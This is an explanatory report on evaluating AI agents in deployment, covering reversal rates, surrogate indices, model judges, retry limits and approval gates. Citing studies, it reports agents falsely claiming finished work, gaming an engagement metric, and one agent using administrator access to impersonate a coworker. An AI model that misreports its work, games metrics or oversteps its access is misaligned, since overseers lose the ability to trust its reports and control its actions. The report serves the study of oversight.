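Doubling the figure would correct it only for agents whose mistakes are found at the same speed. Suppose projects eventually reverse only 20% of a second agent's changes, but 90% of those reversals happen in the first 14 days because its mistakes are obvious. The 14-day reversal rate is then 18% for the second agent and 15% for the first, so the better agent looks worse because its mistakes are found sooner.

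Waiting until every change is old enough would waste the recent data. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses both. Suppose an agent has 1,000 merged changes, all at least 14 days old, and projects reversed 150 of them in the first 14 days. Of the 850 that remained, only 400 are old enough for a full follow-up, and projects later reversed 70 of those. The estimated share that survives is

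(850 / 1,000) × (330 / 400) = 70%,

so the estimated reversal rate is 30%. Simply dividing the 220 observed reversals by 1,000 would have given 22%. The method assumes that the newer changes will age like the older ones, which may be false if a new version of the agent wrote them.

### How long agents' code lasts

Published studies of agents' code have used observation periods of very different lengths. Rahman and colleagues review several, including Xia and Miller's year-long study and their own earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026).

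| Follow-up | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days to 3 weeks | Whether all the lines in a commit stayed unchanged | Human code lasted slightly longer than every agent's |
| 30 days | Whether a later pull request fixed the same file | Agents' pull requests were more likely to need a fix (odds ratio 1.62) |
| 90 days | Later commits to the most-changed file | Fewer for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than for people; about the same for Codex and Devin |
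| At least 5 months | When lines changed, with each pull request counted equally | Agents' lines changed later (hazard ratio 0.83) |
| Up to a year | When lines changed | No significant difference (hazard ratio 1.11) |

The two shortest studies are the least favourable to agents, but they measured different things in different projects, so their short follow-up may not be the reason. *Will It Survive?* is better evidence because it followed the same code throughout. Within 14 days, projects had changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from more closely supervised agents. The hazard ratio for all agents together was 1.01 over those 14 days, so a two-week study would have found no difference from human code. By the end of 2025, projects had changed 34.5% of human lines and 28.0% of agents' lines.

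That difference may not be due to better code. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether projects would modify an agent's code than the code itself was. Code in a frequently edited file gets changed whoever wrote it, so an agent that works mostly in rarely edited files will appear to write lasting code. The comparison also depends on when the code was merged. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code overall, but for pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards, its hazard ratio relative to human code was 0.61.

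Copied code can distort the comparison even more. About 34% of the human lines were in folders for third-party or generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Updating a library can replace all its lines at once. When Rahman and colleagues included those folders and counted every line equally, the share of human lines that projects had changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%.

The labels "agent" and "human" are also imperfect. An audit of 325 merged pull requests labelled "agent" found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% and that people had written 6.2%. Excluding the mislabelled ones barely changed the main result.

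Sorting changes by purpose, to separate fixes from improvements, is error-prone. One early set of keyword rules searched for "auth" to find security work, but also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. The rules classed 29.7% of the later changes to agents' code as preventive maintenance, compared with 18.8% for human code. In later tests, keyword rules agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.38, while language models reached 0.69 to 0.72.

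### When waiting is faster

Late outcomes take longer to collect, but an inaccurate early signal can take longer still, because it requires more attempts. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that one agent succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of attempts it needs from each is

7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,600.

If the evaluator has a *J* of 0.6, the recorded difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. The required number of attempts is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the company now needs about 4,400 per agent.

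If each agent gets 20 jobs a day, collecting the 1,600 attempts needed with true outcomes takes 80 days, and collecting the 4,400 needed with the early signal takes 220. Waiting for the true outcomes is at least as fast if each one is known within 140 days. If the early signal has a *J* of 0.9, it needs only about 1,900 attempts, or 95 days, and is faster whenever the true outcome takes more than about two weeks.

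This comparison favours the early signal in one respect, because it assumes the signal's error rates are the same for both agents. But a company with a million jobs a day can collect 4,400 attempts in minutes, so its only reason to wait for the later outcome is systematic error in the early signal.

### Predicting the late outcome

The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and co-authors proposed in 2019, is a more careful way to act early. It combines several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. For a coding agent, the late outcome might be whether a customer renews after a year. The early measurements might be the share of the agent's edits the customer keeps, the number of complaints, and how often the customer returns in the first week.

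The company uses old records to model how renewals depend on those measurements. It then runs a short A/B test, predicts each customer's chance of renewing, and compares the average prediction for the two versions. If past customers who kept 60% of edits renewed 75% of the time, and similar customers who kept 70% renewed 80% of the time, a version that raises the kept share from 60% to 70% should raise the renewal rate by 5 percentage points.

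*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this prediction. First, no hidden factor can influence both which version customers get and how they behave; random assignment ensures this. Second, the version must affect renewals only through the early measurements, an assumption called surrogacy. Third, the relationship between those measurements and renewals must be the same in the test as in the old records.

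The second assumption is the hardest to defend. People with more free time may both use a product more and stay longer, so old records can exaggerate the effect of extra use on renewal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases early engagement but reduces long-term retention.

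Early results often show the same direction of effect as later ones. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that in 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. High agreement is less impressive if most tests lead to the same decision, and two months is not very long. Still, the paper concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, a company gains more from the extra tests it can run in the time saved than it loses in reliability.

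The index can also do better than a crude early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But after the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on the actual revenue.

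### When the agent learns the index

The exceptions are a particular problem for AI agents because the platform experts found that reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to quality or relevance. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often, so early activity would have been a misleading measure of success. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Similarly, a coding agent that needs three corrections to finish a job could generate more early activity than one that gets it right the first time.

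Optimising an agent for the index can also make the index's predictions wrong. In the old records, customers kept edits mostly because the edits were useful. An agent rewarded for the kept share could make only small, safe edits and leave the difficult work undone. If the share rose from 60% to 80%, the index in the example would predict a renewal rate 10 points higher, but customers who got less done might leave. Surrogacy would fail because the unfinished work affects renewals without appearing in the early measurements. The old relationship between kept edits and renewals would also fail, because a kept edit would no longer be as good a sign of useful work.

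Cursor's agent did something similar when it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Adding a measure of completed work to the index would prevent this, but the agent might find another way to raise its score. A company can reduce the risk by using the index to compare finished versions of the agent and keeping it out of the training reward. Repeatedly choosing the version with the highest index would still favour versions that exploit it, though more slowly.

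Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. If an agent changes every few hours, the version tested would be long out of date by the end of such an experiment, but the company could still use the result to check the index. It could randomly assign about 7,200 customers to each of two versions and keep them there for a year, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the renewal rate from 75% to 77%. If the index had predicted a rise of 5 percentage points and the actual rise was 2, the company would know how much to discount its next prediction.

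## Accepting or rejecting an agent's work in deployment

A company that uses an agent has to decide whether to accept its work before a refund goes out or code goes live, usually without an answer key. A benchmark developer, by contrast, can repair a faulty test and regrade old attempts. How much of the decision the company can safely automate depends on the available evidence, and the easiest evidence to get is the agent's own report.

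### What an agent's report is worth

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for misleading reports in about 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A model judge found severe overselling of this kind in about 1% of all sessions. The rate was 1.8% in sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, but only 0.1% in those from Zhang's own organisation, the AI research group Transluce. The judge counted a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, so these figures leave out milder exaggeration.

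Most of those sessions may have gone well, so the figures don't show how often agents that fail admit it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. In 36% of them, the agent's last message claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't, such as a $686 refund that the database had no record of. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom section, where the simulated customer can check the result, the rate was only 3%, but that is a single section with 15 false claims.

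Newer models still make false claims. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims by Claude Opus 5 on 17 of 97 professional tasks and by GPT-5.6 Sol on 40 of the 97.

Model judges are poor at spotting false claims of success. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more doubtful only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Providing the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the work was done.

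A simple classifier based on word frequencies got about 83% of such pairs right on tasks it hadn't seen. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples from its own work. Advani also reports that, for the same amount of review, the classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's sample and 7% of the classifier's, so with a tenth of cases flagged, even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its sample.

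### A stronger judge or better evidence

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether a strong judge can make up for missing evidence. An agent repeatedly edited a web app's signup pages to attract more signups from simulated users. A gate decided whether to keep each edit. The first gate relied on the agent's report. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but not the number of signups. The third kept an edit only if signups rose.

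The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56% of them did not raise signups. The judge accepted 40% of the unhelpful edits it saw and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. For example, it accepted a short endorsement above the signup button because the text seemed to add no clutter, but signups fell by 10. Signups rose from 33 to an average of 77 with the first gate, 87 with the judge and 113 with the third gate.

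On a second task, the pages had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unhelpful edits on this task, because the files showed whether an edit met the requirements. On the first task, the files showed what had changed but not how users would respond.

In this small pilot, the judge's error rates appear to come from 4 of 10 unhelpful edits and 3 of 8 helpful ones, so the 40% could easily be 20% or 65%. The rates also depend on the simulator, which penalised longer pages and gave no credit for endorsements. Signups were also an imperfect goal. When the agent removed email verification, the judge objected that this would only add unverified signups. The objection counted as a mistake because signups rose by 7, but many companies would agree with the judge.

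The result still suggests that independent evidence can matter more than a stronger judge, provided that something acts on the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs. The researchers compared its labels for where each error began with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, but haven't yet had people check its findings about unused evidence. Advani's judges also saw the responses from the agents' tools. It is therefore safer to have code look up the refund in the payment records and block the case if the refund is missing than to give a judge both the records and the agent's confident message.

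### Retrying until something passes

If a verifier rejects an attempt, a company can have the agent try again. Retrying produces more accepted work but can't make that work more reliable.

Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are right, and the verifier passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 18 are right and pass, and 8 are wrong and pass, so 69% of accepted attempts (18 of 26) are right. Each retry is independent and has the same odds, so this share stays the same no matter how many attempts the agent makes before one is accepted.

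| Attempts allowed | Tasks with right work accepted | Tasks with wrong work accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives impose this limit no matter how much computing power is available. On simple programming problems, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. False negatives matter less because the agent can usually produce another good attempt. In the example, halving the false-positive rate raises the limit from 69% to 82%, while halving the false-negative rate raises it only to 70%.

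The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 38% of the time on half the tasks and 2% on the other half, which still averages 20%. With one attempt per task, 69% of accepted work is right, as before. That share falls to 56% with up to ten attempts and to 50% with no limit on attempts. It falls because the agent soon gets something accepted on the easy tasks, so most later attempts are on hard ones, where 84% of accepted work is wrong.

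Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports it in mathematics too, where human experts more often found an answer wrong if the model had needed many attempts to produce one that the verifier accepted.

Extra attempts can therefore do harm even if they are free to run. In the mixed example, if accepting a wrong result does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit is four attempts, and unlimited retries remove almost all the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested this way.

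In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models and found that a verifier usually raised accuracy more when it came from a different family than the model it was checking. Models gained least from checking their own answers.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula. If *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, then for tasks of equal difficulty

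chance of accepting right work within *N* attempts = share of accepted work that is right × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

Iyengar also tested generating all the attempts first and submitting the one with the highest score. This can beat the limit if the highest scores are especially reliable. On a set of maths problems, it was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On hard science questions it was right 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

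The limit also doesn't strictly apply when the agent learns why the verifier rejected its work, because the next attempt is then no longer independent of the last one. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a judge that vetoes about a quarter of sessions, after which the agent corrects itself half the time. Some of those corrections may satisfy the judge without fixing a real fault, and Spotify couldn't tell how many because it had not yet evaluated the judge.

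### Combining evaluators

Teams often run the cheapest evaluator first. Tests reject work that plainly fails, a model judge reviews what passes, and people handle uncertain or high-stakes cases. Spotify's judge, for example, runs after all the other automated checks and compares the change with the original request. It most often vetoes a change because the agent went beyond its instructions, which ordinary tests may not detect.

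A second evaluator adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent produces 600 good changes and 400 bad ones. The tests and the judge each pass 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, and their mistakes on good changes are independent.

| | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 540 | 80 | 87% |
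| Tests, then a judge with independent errors | 486 | 16 | 97% |
| Tests, then a judge that shares half the false passes | 486 | 40 | 92% |
| Tests, then a judge that shares all the false passes | 486 | 80 | 86% |

In the last row, the judge catches no bad changes and rejects 54 good ones, so the company would be better off without it. The judge has the same error rates in all three rows that include it, so measuring each evaluator separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The company has to measure the judge's error rates on work that has already passed the tests.

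Adding judges also helps less when they make the same errors, as Kohli found with panels. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to the maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the extra calls didn't help. On the science questions, extra calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by up to 4.8 points.

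People can resolve disagreements between evaluators. In the example, if the evaluators' errors are independent, 118 of the 1,000 changes pass the tests but fail the judge's review, and 54 of those are good. A reviewer could recover the 54 by checking only those 118. But nobody would look at the bad changes that both evaluators passed.

Some wrongful rejections are easy to trace to a faulty test. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of tests written by AI models, found that 88% to 96% of each model's wrongful rejections came from tests that rejected everything. If a newly written test has never passed anything, a person should probably inspect the test before blaming the agent.

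### Thresholds set by the cost of each error

A judge that gives a score instead of a verdict lets a company choose the minimum score for accepting an agent's work. The right threshold depends on how harmful it would be to accept bad work or reject good work.

Suppose that accepting a bad change costs $400, rejecting a good one costs $100, and a review costs $20 and always gives the right answer. If *p* is the chance that a change is good, the expected costs are

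- accept: (1 − *p*) × $400
- reject: *p* × $100
- review: $20.

The company should accept automatically when *p* is above 95%, reject automatically when it is below 20%, and review everything in between. Without a reviewer, it should accept anything above 80%. If a bad change would cost $10,000, it should accept automatically only above 99.8%, and few evaluators can estimate *p* that precisely. Even a weak evaluator may be good enough for a suggestion that a programmer can dismiss with a keystroke.

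A company can use the same reasoning to decide how many conversations to review. Suppose its agents report 10,000 conversations as successes and 7% of those reports are false, as in Advani's sample. At the detection rates Advani measured, reviewing the 1,000 conversations that the classifier ranks as most suspicious would catch about 500 of the 700 false successes. Reviewing the next 1,000 would catch about 120 more, or roughly one for every eight reviews. The second thousand is worth reviewing only if a missed false success costs the company more than about eight reviews.

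To read a judge's score as a probability, a company has to group past work by score and count how much of each group proved good. It should do this separately for easy and hard tasks, since judges' accuracy can vary with difficulty. When Iyengar used average error rates to predict the benefit of extra judge calls on the science questions, the prediction was about twice the real gain. The company can update its figures as reversals, complaints and other signals from use arrive, but these cover only accepted work, so it also has to review some rejected work to learn whether it rejects too much.

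The best threshold also depends on what happens after a rejection. Iyengar studied an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Filtering its patches through a judge at a fixed threshold reduced that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planner therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. That policy suits a benchmark, where a wrong patch scores the same as no patch. In deployment a wrong patch is often worse than none, so a filter may be worth using even for a single attempt.

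### Actions that nobody can undo

Reviewing finished work is too late if the agent has already sent money or deleted data. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It used its administrator access to rename its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for the rest of the run. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back. In some systems, a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made.

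It is therefore safest to require approval before such actions. The agent can prepare a payment, but separate software holds it until a person approves the exact amount and recipient. The approval should cover only that request, because the agent may write a different one if it tries again. The approver also needs evidence beyond the agent's own description, such as the original invoice.

Approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Companies can also make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days or releasing a change to a few users first. A company can test how well approvers catch bad requests by occasionally inserting harmless requests that they should refuse.

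### Auditing a random sample of accepted work

To estimate how much bad work it accepts automatically, a company has to check a random sample of that work, because reviewing only suspicious cases misses bad work that looks fine to every evaluator. If auditors find 9 bad changes in a random sample of 300, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. For 10,000 accepted changes, that interval corresponds to about 160 to 560 bad ones. If auditors find none in 300, the rate is probably below about 1%.

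A 1% error rate may be fine for small refunds but not for large ones, and a sample of 300 could easily include no large refunds. The company can sample high-value tasks at a higher rate, then weight the results by how common each kind of task is. The auditors should look for evidence that the original evaluators didn't have, such as whether the customer received the money. If they only reread the transcript, they may repeat the judge's mistakes.

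The sample should also grow whenever the company replaces the agent, because the old error rates may no longer apply. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same short programming problems, using the same basic tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, though GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs.
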